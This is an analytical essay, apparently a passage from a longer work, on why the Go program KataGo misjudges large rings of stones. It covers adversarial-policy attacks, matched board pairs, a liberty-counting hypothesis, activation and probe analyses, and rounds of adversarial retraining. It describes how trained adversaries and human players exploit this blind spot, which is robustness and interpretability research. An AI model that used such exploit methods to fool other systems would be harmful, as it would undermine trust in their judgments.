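The way the search revises its ratings bears on the disjunction problem. If a high value output meant "Black is winning, or Black has a ring of the fatal kind", the two ratings would be consistent and the search would have nothing to correct. But the search treats them as conflicting estimates of the same thing and lets the later one override the earlier. That is some reason to think the first rating was false, though Wu designed the search to use the outputs this way. Whether a system's use of a state can settle what the state means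 is a question for a theory of content.

Whether the full system, meaning the network and the search together, makes the error depends on the number of visits. With 1,600 visits, it chose a losing move in all sixteen positions. With 500,000 visits, it was right in thirteen of them. In the five positions where a billion visits failed, it was wrong with about a hundred times as much search as programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

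Wang and colleagues grant that an infinite search would evaluate every move perfectly, which means KataGo could correct even these errors given enough time. But the same is true of a network with random weights, so eventual correction is no evidence either way about what KataGo represents. The correction may also take impractically long. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* cites a proof that, in the worst case, the time this kind of search needs can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

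Correction within a practical number of visits is more informative, because it makes the network's output resemble a first impression that a person drops on reflection. But a person who senses danger can decide to think for longer, whereas KataGo's number of visits was fixed in advance. The network's near-certainty also gives no sign that the position needs a closer look.

A correction from search changes the evaluation of one position but not the network's weights, so the raw network would make the same mistake if the position came up again. The website *Igo Hatsuyōron 120* (2019), discussing a famous Go problem from the early 1700s, explains that programs can work out tactics but cannot update their basic judgment as they play. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, reports that earlier programs, including a version of KataGo, almost completely failed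 to understand the same problem and missed many of its key moves because of the unusual shapes.

Only training can correct the error permanently. The policy output learns from the search, which can remove a mistake only if self-play reaches positions where the mistake occurs and the search used in training evaluates them correctly. In the later part of the 2022 network's training, KataGo's full searches used 1,500 visits, slightly fewer than the 1,600 with which it lost the sixteen games. The value output learns from the results of games, but in self-play KataGo is also the opponent, and it is unlikely to attack a ring that it evaluates as safe.

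## Positions that differ by one stone, and the liberty-counting hypothesis

The positions in which KataGo loses its ring are odd in several ways. Besides the ring, there is usually a very large group with few liberties, enemy stones inside it, sometimes a ko, and a huge lead on the rest of the board. Any of these might upset the network's evaluation, and neither the games nor the search tests separate their effects. Wang and colleagues, and Wu separately, tried to do so by breaking the ring, keeping everything else that matters the same, and comparing KataGo's evaluations of the original and edited positions.

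### Breaking the ring and keeping the rest

The method needs two boards on which a perfect player would make the same judgment. The same groups are alive, the liberty counts match, the same side is winning and the same move is best, but a group closes into a ring on only one board. If the network rates the boards alike, the ring isn't misleading it there. If the ratings are far apart, the ring is affecting them, and at least one rating is wrong as a judgment of the position. Nobody plays the positions out, so KataGo's later blunders cannot affect the result, as they could when the team compared KataGo's estimates with how games ended.

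Most ways of breaking a ring change the game. Removing a black stone, for example, gives its black neighbours a liberty and may give the white stones inside a way out. Recolouring the stone changes less, because the point stays occupied and the neighbouring black stones gain no liberty there.

Wang and colleagues made three such pairs.

| Position | Edit that breaks the ring | Status of the ring's stones | Reported effect on the evaluation |
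|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | swap the colours of two adjacent stones | dead | dramatic change in many KataGo networks |
| From a game that a team member played against KataGo | change the colour of one stone | dead | dramatic change in many KataGo networks |
| Adapted from a game between KataGo and the adversary | move one stone by one point | alive | none reported |

The board built by hand is the easiest to check, because the team kept it simple and left few moves available. Its score is the same with and without the ring. On the board from the team member's game, the edit changes the score by at most one point. KataGo's side has already lost in both versions of both boards, so a network that rates the two versions of either board very differently must be badly wrong about one of them.

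Wang and colleagues tested nine KataGo networks without search: the 2022 network, four earlier ones and four later ones, of which the last two had trained on some ring positions. They call the change in evaluation dramatic without giving figures, so the pairs show that the ring has a large effect but not how large it is or how it varied among the networks.

The pair with the living ring needed more care because, in the original game, KataGo had just completed the ring by playing one of the stones that the team wanted to edit. The team gave KataGo a nearby connecting move instead, so that the latest move, which is one of the network's inputs, was not part of the edit. The lack of a reported change is not evidence against an effect of the ring. The stones are safe and KataGo is winning on both boards, so a network that overrated the ring would still get the right answer. KataGo could also still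 close the edited ring, and the annotated game against the adversary suggested that the network treats a ring with one stone missing much like a complete one.

There are only three pairs, but each supports a strong inference, because an edit this small leaves little else that could explain a large change. The main gap is that the value output was trained to predict the results of KataGo's games against itself. The edit doesn't change the result with best play, but KataGo might play on differently from the two boards, so a change in the value output might not be an error.

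### Surrounded groups without a ring

Wu made a similar comparison to answer an objection. The explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reported his idea that KataGo's way of counting liberties fails when stones form a loop. Its author doubted that this could fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems involving interior liberties. Wu replied in the comments that this supports his view. He argued that if KataGo handles interior liberties well without a large ring and fails with one, the ring is what causes the failure.

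He illustrated the point with three positions. In position A, black stones surround a white group and connect in a complete loop. In positions B and C, black stones surround a white group just as tightly but do not form a loop. KataGo consistently misjudged positions like A but had no trouble with positions like B and C. The result was the same whether most of the surrounding group's liberties were outside it or between it and the white stones inside.

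A crosscut breaks the black ring without letting the white group out. It is a square of four points with black stones on one diagonal and white stones on the other. Stones connect only along the lines, so the black ring is broken there, but the white stones inside are still not connected to the white stones outside.

Wu's comparison is also evidence against another explanation. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one player suggested that KataGo assumes the stones inside its group are dead, and so misses the liberties they take up while they remain on the board. If that were enough to cause the error, KataGo should also misjudge B and C, where the inner group is just as shut in. The assumption may still contribute, but only in combination with the ring.

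Wu also states the direction of the change, which Wang and colleagues do not. He reports that in many positions the adversary had caused KataGo to misjudge, breaking the ring removed the error, even when he preserved the other tactical features. This is a developer's account of his own tests, with one illustration and no count of positions, so it carries less weight than a published experiment. But it agrees with the pairs that Wang and colleagues published, and together they make it hard to doubt that the ring itself causes the error.

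### How a network could count liberties

Wu's hypothesis explains why a ring should matter to a network that handles other large groups well. Most layers of KataGo's convolutional network compute each point's values from only the three-by-three square around it, so information travels at most one point per layer. According to Wu, an ordinary block contains two of these layers, so the 40-block 2022 network has about 80 steps to pass information along a group. The few layers that pool over the whole board are not an obvious way to count one group's liberties, because a board-wide average mixes the liberties of every group.

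Wu suggests that such a network would easily learn to use some of its channels for running totals. Suppose a black stone has one liberty of its own and receives totals of 3 from its east neighbour and 1 from its west neighbour. It passes 4 to the west and 2 to the east, because it never sends a neighbour's own total back to that neighbour. It passes nothing to a point that holds an enemy stone.

In symbols, let $\ell_s$ be the number of liberties that touch stone $s$, and let $m_{s\to t}$ be the total that $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$. Then each step computes

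$$m_{s\to t} = \ell_s + \sum_{n\neq t} m_{n\to s}$$

where $n$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $s$. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus all the totals arriving from its neighbours.

This method is correct for a group that branches but never closes into a loop (a tree), because there is only one route between any two stones, so each stone's liberty count reaches every other stone once. In a ring, a total can travel all the way round and return to the stone where it started. The total doesn't record which stones it has already passed, so the network adds the same liberties again on every lap.

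In another comment on the same post, Wu describes this as a contest between two simple definitions of a liberty count. The true count is the number of different empty points next to the group. The other is the running total, with a deduction for an empty point that touches the group from more than one side. The true count is more elegant mathematically, but the running total is easier to compute, because a correct count requires remembering which points have already been visited. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine for exploring networks and leave out the check for places already visited, so the routine works on trees but goes wrong on loops.

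### A worked example

The following toy model is an illustration, not a description of what KataGo computes. A line of 20 black stones has six liberties, each touching only one stone (stones 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18). Every total starts at zero, and one step corresponds to one layer of the network. A second case bends the same stones into a ring, so that stone 20 touches stone 1, and keeps the same six liberties. The table gives the estimate at stone 1, which has no liberty of its own.

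| Steps | Stone 1 in the line | Stone 1 in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 | 6 | 24 |
| 80 | 6 | 48 |

In the line, the estimate rises until it has taken in the furthest liberty, at stone 18, and then stays at 6. In the ring it reaches 6 sooner, because totals arrive from both sides. But it keeps rising. After 20 steps, a full lap in each direction has counted every liberty twice, and each further 20 steps adds 12. For a ring of $n$ stones with $L$ liberties, the estimate at stone $s$ after $k$ full laps is

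$$\ell_s + 2kL$$

No fixed number of steps gives the right estimate for both shapes. The ring's estimate is right at 10 steps, so a network could get rings of this size right by stopping there. But it would then be wrong about the line, where information from only half the group has reached stone 1.

Suppose that the white stones around the ring have ten liberties, Black has six, and the two sides share none. White then wins the capturing race whoever moves first. But an estimate of 24 liberties for Black makes Black seem to be winning comfortably, so playing elsewhere looks sensible.

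The model also reproduces the result of the matched pairs. If stone 11, which has no liberties of its own, is white instead of black, the remaining black stones form a line of 19, and their true liberty count is still six. But totals can no longer travel around the cycle, so the estimate at stone 1 settles at 6, compared with 24 after 40 steps when stone 11 was black. White has ten liberties and now wins the race by both the true count and the estimate.

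### Why training might settle on a faulty method

Training does little to push a network toward the harder method if the easy one almost never fails. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years, and Go commentators treat it as news.

The penalty on the value output gives a rough idea of how weak the pressure to correct this error is. Suppose that one game in a thousand contained a misjudged ring, and that at every position in that game the network gave the losing side a 99 percent chance of winning, for a penalty of about 6.9 each time. Averaged over all the games, these errors would add about 0.007 per position, less than half the 0.015 penalty for giving 99 percent to the side that wins. The real figure would be smaller, because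 a ring exists for only part of a game.

Many rings also survive even though the network miscounts their liberties, as Wu points out in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19. Closing into a ring can turn false eyes into real ones, as in the two-headed dragon, so a group that the network judges safe because of a miscount is often safe anyway. The result of the game then reinforces the faulty way of counting.

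Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, appear in practically every game, but they do not teach the network how to handle large ones. A few layers are enough to take in a whole small ring, and the network needs to recognize these shapes to count eyes. It can learn them as patterns, without a general method for loops.

The correct method would also take a lot of the network's capacity. The layers do not share weights, so the network has to learn each step of the relay separately. To avoid counting liberties twice, it would have to store some record of where the liberties in each total came from or which parts of the ring the total covered. That record would use more capacity in many layers, for a gain in one game in a thousand.

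Wu is more than 70 percent confident that the main reason for the error is convolutional networks combined with a shortage of ring positions in the training games, though he allows that the details may be wrong. He hypothesizes the more specific claim, that KataGo learned the running total, "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

### Liberties, eyes, or something else

Wu's account in the Life in 19x19 thread is less specific about what the network counts. He describes, as an oversimplification, a procedure that starts anywhere in the group and moves along it in every direction, counting eyes, liberties or both, until it reaches the ends. If it finds two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, the network treats the group as alive. A large ring has no ends, so the procedure never finishes.

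The difference between eyes and liberties matters for the three-move traps in the search experiments. White's two moves and KataGo's reply between them could fill at most three of the ring's liberties, so the ring had at most three. KataGo's input marks liberty counts from one to three, and ordinary code computes these marks correctly, so the network's input already included the right number when it misjudged these rings. An incorrect running total could still have outweighed the mark in later layers, but the network did not need a running total to get the number of liberties.

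A double count of eyes explains these cases more easily. A group with exactly two liberties may be about to be captured, or it may be safe because those liberties are its two eyes. The input mark is the same in both cases, so the network has to work out the eyes itself. A count of eyes that went once around a ring in one direction would include a single eye twice, and the network would then treat the ring as safe despite its few liberties. In the explainer's instructions for human attackers, however, they start filling liberties while they still seem to be losing the race. The ring may then have far more than three liberties, and a wrong liberty count could cause the network's error directly. Both mistakes may occur, and the published pairs were not designed to distinguish them, since each edit leaves both the ring's liberties and its status unchanged.

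If KataGo overcounts liberties, its errors should all make rings look safer than they are. The same overcount can make KataGo overrate or underrate its own position, depending on who owns the ring. If KataGo owns it, KataGo rates a lost position as won. If the opponent owns it, KataGo may rate stones it can capture as safe, and so underrate its own position. One player in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* described games of this second kind, in which KataGo played elsewhere or started a complicated ko instead of killing the adversary's big group. Overcounting can therefore be consistent with another post in the thread, which says that errors about rings go both ways and that KataGo may take a won position for a lost one as well as the reverse. A safe ring that KataGo rates as dead would be a counterexample.

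### Other explanations that fit the pairs

The pairs show that closing the ring changes the evaluation, but not what the network computes when the ring closes. The layers might relay a vaguer signal than a liberty count, such as "strong friendly stones lie this way". That signal could also go round the ring and build up, and breaking the ring would stop it. Or the network might have learned that a complete wall round enemy stones usually belongs to a safe group, and judge the ring by its shape without counting anything. Either could produce the results of Wang and colleagues, and those from Wu's positions A, B and C.

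Lengthening the ring while keeping its liberties the same could separate these explanations. If the running-total explanation is right, the overcount should depend on how many laps the totals complete. With 80 layers, they can complete at most four laps of a 20-stone ring and two of a 40-stone ring, so the network's confidence in the ring should fall as it gets longer. A network that reacted only to a closed wall would have no obvious reason to become less confident. The three published pairs cannot show this because they use different rings on different boards.

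The simple model also assumes that totals travel without loss. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) shows why that may be unrealistic. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some of the network's channels carry its plan from square to square, and on a very large level the plan fades and cannot extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. If the totals in the toy ring lost a tenth of their size at each step, the estimate at stone 1 would level off at about 5.5 instead of rising without limit. Turning stone 11 white would lower it to about 3.5. The intact ring would still look stronger than the broken one, but the effect would be much smaller, and the network would no longer have a correct count for either ring.

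Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudge rings, and all are convolutional, which fits Wu's account. When Wu proposed it, he said he had no idea whether a transformer, in which any point can draw directly on any other, would do better. The team behind the attack later trained one, and it still lost to a retrained adversary in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. So passing totals between neighbours cannot be the whole reason Go programs misjudge rings, though it may still be why the 2022 network does.

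The hypothesis also overstates how well the network handles groups without rings. Before the adversary settled on rings, it consistently beat the raw network by capturing large groups, most of which were not rings. Wang and colleagues add that Go programs have sometimes overlooked that an unusually large group could be captured on the next move. A method that was exact for every branching group would not make these mistakes, so the network's count is probably approximate everywhere and least accurate when the group forms a ring.

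To confirm the hypothesis, someone would have to find the totals inside the network and change them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* did something comparable with a Sokoban network. It identified the channels that carry the plan and altered the weights so that the plan travelled further without fading, and the network then solved the level it had failed. For KataGo, this would mean finding channels whose values grow with each lap of a ring, cutting them off at one stone, and checking whether the evaluation drops as it does when that stone changes colour. Wu's hypothesis has no such support yet, although Wang and colleagues did record the network's activations on their pairs of boards.

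## What the network's internal activity shows

Closing the ring changes KataGo's evaluation, so the network's computations for the open and closed rings must diverge somewhere. Wang and colleagues looked for where this happens and narrowed the search to a few channels, but did not find the cause.

### Nine versions of one network

The team tested nine successive versions of the 40-block network on its boards, spaced about 250 million training steps apart. The last two had trained on ring positions. If they differ from the 2022 network much more than the other versions do, the ring games are probably the reason, because ordinary training continued throughout.

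For this comparison the team used the dead ring from a team member's game. Activations grow larger in later layers, and so do the differences between networks. The team therefore divided the largest difference at each layer $\ell$ by the 2022 network's largest activation there:

$$D_\ell = \frac{\max_i\,\lvert a^{\text{other}}_{\ell,i} - a^{2022}_{\ell,i}\rvert}{\max_i\,\lvert a^{2022}_{\ell,i}\rvert}$$

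Here $i$ runs over every channel and every point of the board. The versions hardly differ up to about layer 11. The newest version then gradually diverges from the others, clearly from about layer 16 and most sharply at layers 21 and 22. When the team averaged each channel over the board before comparing the versions, both ring-trained versions separated from the rest after layer 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that the misjudgment arises in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21.

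Retraining could also have taught later layers to discount a wrong liberty count from early layers, in which case the early layers would look the same before and after retraining. The measure $D_\ell$ also depends on a single extreme value out of the 92,416 in each layer.

The timing fits Wu's hypothesis that the network adds up liberties as it passes totals from stone to stone. In the toy model, the overcount begins once the totals have travelled halfway round the ring. For a ring of 40 stones, this takes 20 steps, or ten two-layer blocks. The team counted the input layer as layer 1, so the tenth block is layer 11. But any other signal that travels from stone to stone would take just as long.

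### Two channels at layer 26

The team then plotted all 256 channels of layer 26 separately. Most differ little between the 2022 network and the newest version, but two or three, especially those labelled M4 and K15, differ across the entire board. Layer 25 has no similar channels. Some channels in early layers also differ across the whole board, but only slightly.

Next, the team compared the 2022 network's activations on the boards with intact and broken rings, and the same channels stood out. As a control, the team made a fourth pair in which the ring was already broken on both boards and only the most recent move differed.

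| Comparison | What differs | M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network and newest version, same dead ring | training | strong change |
| Dead ring from a game, intact and broken | colour of one stone | strong change |
| Dead ring built by hand, intact and broken | colours of two stones | strong change, opposite sign |
| Living ring, intact and broken | position of one stone | visible but fainter |
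| Control, broken on both boards | most recent move | nothing unusual |

The control shows that these channels do not react to every small edit. But the team had no pair in which an ordinary group changes from alive to dead, so the channels may also react to things other than rings.

The change covers points far from the ring. One stone's influence can spread that far, since crossing the board takes 18 steps and the network has taken about 50 by layer 26. The pooling layers can spread it faster. M4 and K15 look more like a single quantity that describes the whole position than markers of where the ring is.

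### What the two channels might carry

The channels may register the ring. They would then be correct, and the mistake would lie in how later layers respond to them. This would be a case of what Baker and colleagues describe, in which a state carries the right information but the rest of the system misuses it. Alternatively, the channels may carry an estimate of the ring's safety, which would be false when the ring is dead. That would be a misrepresentation if a theory of content supports this reading of the channels.

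The channels changed even though none of the edits affected whether the ring was alive, so they cannot simply be tracking its actual status.

The effect of retraining suggests that the channels estimate safety rather than only detect rings. Wang and colleagues report that training on ring games changed the channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. Retraining should lower a safety estimate for a dead ring, because the old estimate was too high. A channel that only detected rings would have no obvious reason to change in this way, since the retrained network still has to detect them. However, the retrained network may have moved its ring detector to other channels.

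The living ring seems to support the same conclusion, but its fainter effect is weak evidence. The team suggests that the effect is fainter because the group is alive with or without the illusion that the ring creates. A plain ring detector should respond equally to living and dead rings. But in this pair KataGo could still close the broken ring, and if the network responds to such a near-ring as it does to a ring, a ring detector would also show a smaller difference.

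The sign of the activations is more informative. Wang and colleagues found that it depends on whose turn it is. A ring's presence does not, so a ring detector would have to register something like "the player to move owns the ring". An estimate from the point of view of the player to move would naturally change sign with the turn.

That also fits a third possibility, that the channels carry an estimate of who is winning. Breaking a dead ring changes the network's evaluation greatly, while breaking the living ring leaves KataGo winning on both boards. An estimate of the result would also be the same kind of quantity everywhere on the board. If this is right, M4 and K15 reflect the consequences of an earlier misjudgment by the network. Wang and colleagues warn that the channels may not be the root cause, since the networks already differ substantially in earlier layers.

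Two more kinds of board could separate these possibilities. In the first, the ring is dead but its owner is far enough ahead to win anyway, as happened in the one game that Pelrine lost to the bot on KGS. Breaking the ring should then change a safety estimate but barely change an estimate of the winner. In the second, a single move decides the fate of a large group that is not a ring. A ring detector should not respond to it.

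The evidence for this comes from three pairs of boards and a control. The team found the two channels by looking for bright squares in its plots, but a large change is not necessarily an important one. Later layers might ignore M4 and K15 and respond to small changes in many other channels. Testing this would require altering the channels and checking whether the evaluation changes, which the team did not do.

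### Reading features off a layer

Researchers often use a probe to find out what a layer contains. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some feature of the input from the network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of the number of empty targets in a Sokoban puzzle. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer $k$,

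$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe learns. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses the same idea when it trains a new output for reading ladders on top of a frozen Go network.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, probed two Go networks for human concepts. One had learned by imitating recorded games and played at about 1 kyu, and the other was ELF OpenGo. The study used 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers. For each position, the probes predicted whether the reviewer's comment used a Go term such as "eye" or "atari" (a threat to capture on the next move).

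Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a position whose comment uses the term above one whose comment does not, so guessing would score 0.5. On ELF OpenGo, the probes scored 0.86 for "ko" and 0.73 for both "atari" and "eye". They averaged 0.98 on features that a simple rule can find on the board, such as walls and cuts. The rule-based features were easiest to read in early layers, and the terms from the comments were easiest to read in later ones.

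Wu found that ELF OpenGo, among other programs, misjudges rings badly. A network can therefore contain readable information related to eyes and still misjudge a group that forms a ring. These probes cannot show whether that information is wrong for rings, because they were trained to predict what a reviewer would mention, not how many eyes a group has.

Probes also don't establish whether the network uses the information they find. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes mainly show that information is present, while interventions, which alter the activations, mainly show that the network uses it. The paper's example is Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes can reconstruct the board from its activations, but similar probes fail on a network with random weights, so the information comes from training. To test whether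 the network uses this information, researchers change the encoded board and check whether the predicted moves change to match. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports an intervention study of this kind.

A network can encode information about the board without using it to choose moves. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes a program for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. The program's activations encode which points no longer matter, but it still plays on them.

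### Solutions that disappear before the output

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without search. They applied the network's final output stage to the activations of each earlier layer, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

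In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network preferred. Late layers shift towards safe moves, and Sandmann and colleagues suspected that this shift leads the network to reject the winning moves, most of which involve a sacrifice. They tested this by altering the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then found the winning move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

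This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than any comparison of activations. It does not prove that the change only let the network use solutions it had already found, because on a general set of puzzles the same change also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are useful in puzzles, so a network that gives less weight to threats will solve more of them for that reason too.

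KataGo's middle layers might likewise rank the saving move first, and its later layers might then override that ranking. Researchers could check this with little effort, because the same method gives readable results on Leela Zero, another convolutional Go network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that Leela Zero's most likely moves stand out by layer 10, although the full output resembles the final one only after layer 30.

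Two differences from the chess program suggest that KataGo's error goes deeper than a late override. First, KataGo's value output is also wrong. It rates a position as nearly won just after the mistake that loses the ring. Second, KataGo's search, with about as many visits as in training, chose a losing move in all sixteen test positions, so training would mostly have pushed the policy toward the wrong move. By contrast, when Sandmann and colleagues ran the chess program's training search on their puzzles, it put 93.1 percent of its visits on the winning move.

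### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would read the liberty count and life status of rings from the network's activations, alter the activations that encode them, and see whether the evaluation and chosen move change. It would first need rings whose true status is certain. Ordinary code can count liberties, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that prove the answers to local life-and-death problems. A Go network misjudged a rare pattern in one of these problems, probably because such patterns seldom appear in training.

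Rings from real games may be too large for such solvers, but a researcher could build rings whose status follows from the rules. For example, a black ring is dead if it has no room for two eyes and the white groups inside and outside it each have two, because Black cannot capture any of those groups to save it.

The researcher would then train the probes on ordinary groups only and apply them to rings. The liberty probe should concentrate on counts of four or more, since KataGo receives the lower counts as input. Three results would be especially informative:

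- The liberty probe reads too high and the life probe reads "alive". The network has probably miscounted.
- The liberty probe is right but the life probe reads "alive". The error arises between the count and the judgment of life.
- Both probes are right but the value output is wrong. The network has the information and misuses it, as the chess network does.

In the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu recommends starting with eyes. His tests suggest that the networks misjudge eyes in rings in the same way as liberties. Eyes are also easier to study, because a network needs to count only up to two and a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive whatever surrounds it, whereas the effect of a high liberty count depends on the neighbouring groups. Wu also expects the networks to track something vaguer than literal liberties, closer to the number of moves an opponent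 would really need to capture the group. A liberty probe could therefore disagree with the true count even on groups that the network handles well.

The intervention could follow *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, in which Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero reads ladders. Du used 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether a stone blocked the ladder. The network gave the ladder move an average probability of about 40 percent without the blocking stone and 3 percent with it. Du then ran the network on the unblocked board but replaced some activations with those from the blocked board, a method called activation patching. Replacing one channel in the first five layers, 1,805 numbers in all, produced 79.9 percent of the full effect. The next most important channel produced 15.7 percent.

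Applied to KataGo, the measure would be

$$\text{effect} = \frac{v_{\text{patched}} - v_{\text{ring}}}{v_{\text{broken}} - v_{\text{ring}}}$$

where $v$ is the value output on a log-odds scale, for the patched run, the intact ring and the broken ring. Patching M4 and K15 at layer 26 means replacing 722 numbers. An effect near zero would show that these channels hardly matter to the evaluation, and one near 100 percent that they carry almost all of the ring's influence. The researcher could then lower the decoded liberty count or life status of a ring that KataGo can still save, and check whether the policy starts to propose the saving move.

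Even a clear result would not fully solve the disjunction problem. A probe trained on ordinary groups cannot distinguish a state that means "alive" from one that means "alive, or a ring of the fatal kind", because its training examples contain no such rings. The intervention would show that the network treats a dead ring like a living group. Whether that makes the state false depends on which theory of content one accepts.

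No published study up to October 2026 appears to have run this experiment on KataGo or altered M4 and K15. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, earlier titled *Go has been un-solved*, Du wrote in 2023 that one group had worked on a problem related to liberty counting but "didn't get very far". She still expected a rough explanation of the ring attack to be not very hard to find. Wang and colleagues' measurements stop at networks from early 2023. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that later networks with much more ring training still lost to new ring attacks, so the error persisted after M4 and K15 changed.

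## Retraining KataGo and replacing its architecture

Wu trained KataGo on rings without waiting for anyone to find the cause of the error inside the network, and the effect of that training is evidence about the cause. If a single faulty computation lies behind all the misjudged rings, training that repairs it should help with every ring, including kinds absent from the training games. In the toy model of liberty counting, for example, a network that learned to stop counting after one lap would get long and short rings right at the same time. But training can also lower the loss by teaching the network that certain arrangements of stones are dangerous, in which case it would still misjudge arrangements it hadn't met.

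An adversary is trained to find any ring that KataGo still misjudges, so a network that judges 99 of every 100 kinds of ring correctly could lose most of its games to an adversary that has found the remaining kind. A new adversary's success therefore shows that the repair is incomplete, but not how much of the problem is left.

### KataGo's own remedy

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with a ring in danger. KataGo plays both sides from there, so its training data includes what happens to the ring. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the share was 0.08 percent at first, and the starting positions were hand-written imitations of the original adversary's strategy. Online players then found other configurations that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Based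 on Wu's estimate of how rarely such rings occur naturally, even the initial 0.08 percent increased their number in the training data by at least 80 percent.

Retraining KataGo on imitations of the attack took several hundred million training steps, but eventually the original adversary won no games against it. Wang and colleagues then resumed training their adversary, this time against KataGo's May 2023 network, and it won 47 percent of its games at 4096 visits.

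Members of the same team then trained the May 2023 adversary further against a series of newer networks. It won 65 percent of games at 4096 visits against the December 2023 network, which had had more than twice as much ring training. The group inside this adversary's rings almost always had the same shape, and the team suspects that ring training had left fewer shapes to exploit.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary's games, along with some from another adversary that exploited the rule against repeating positions. KataGo improved much faster this time, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. The team then trained the May 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network, which took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 processor. The retrained adversary builds a bigger, oblong ring. It won 75 percent of its games at 4096 visits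 and 56 percent at 65,536.

The newest adversary's results against older networks suggest that retraining left an existing weakness in place rather than creating a new one. It won 35 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that network won 27 percent. So the December 2023 network already misjudged the oblong ring, and Wu's February positions corrected the misjudgment of one kind of ring but not the other.

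### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The team also tried much more extensive adversarial training. Starting from the 2022 network and the original adversary, they trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the network first played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When its win rate levelled off, the adversary trained against the improved network. The adversary led the network into ring positions, so nobody had to choose them by hand.

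Over the nine rounds, training the network took 282 days of V100 computing, far less than the 5,114 days it took to train the adversaries. At 256 visits, the network soon beat each adversary in more than 95 percent of games, though it rarely reached 100 percent. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, but that isn't evidence that it had learned a general lesson, because its training data still included the games from every earlier round.

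The adversaries kept finding new versions of the cyclic attack. In the first round the inner group was small and alive, and in the second it was very large. In rounds four to six the adversary staked out its own territory and let the network cut off a small group at the edge of it. Later attacks used inner groups with one to three kos, and the last used a small diamond of stones inside a square ring. A person can answer all of these by capturing the inner group, which has few liberties, before losing the ring. Pelrine and his colleagues think someone who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

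| Network | Ring training | Adversary's wins, 4096 visits | Adversary's wins, 65,536 visits | Adversary's computing as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | not given | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| 2022 network after nine rounds | 18% of games | 59% | 42% | 26% |

Each network faced a different adversary, and some adversaries trained for longer than others, so the differences between rows don't necessarily mean that KataGo got worse between 2023 and 2024.

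The nine rounds of retraining did make KataGo harder to exploit at high visit counts. The team trained two more adversaries against the final network, without access to the intermediate versions. These adversaries won 81 and 91 percent of their games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 percent at 4096, whereas the original adversary still won games against the 2022 network at ten million visits. The defended network was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 percent of its games against the 2022 network.

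Both of the extra adversaries won with rings, even though one had started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on rings and so was free to find another attack. The ring it captures has several places where two pairs of the network's stones face each other across a gap. These are normally strong connections, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of them. The network connects instead of capturing one of the many adversary stones that were down to their last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. After nine rounds of training on rings, the network still overlooked that its ring was one move from capture.

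### A player without convolution

If Wu's account of liberty counting were the whole explanation, a network without convolution should judge rings better. The team tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The transformer divides the board into squares of two by two points, and in each of its 16 layers any square can use information from any other. The team kept the same inputs and output layers. The network learned only from its own games, so it could not have learned the error by imitating a convolutional player.

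Its training took 563 days of V100 computing, a small fraction of what was used to train KataGo's networks. The team estimates that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

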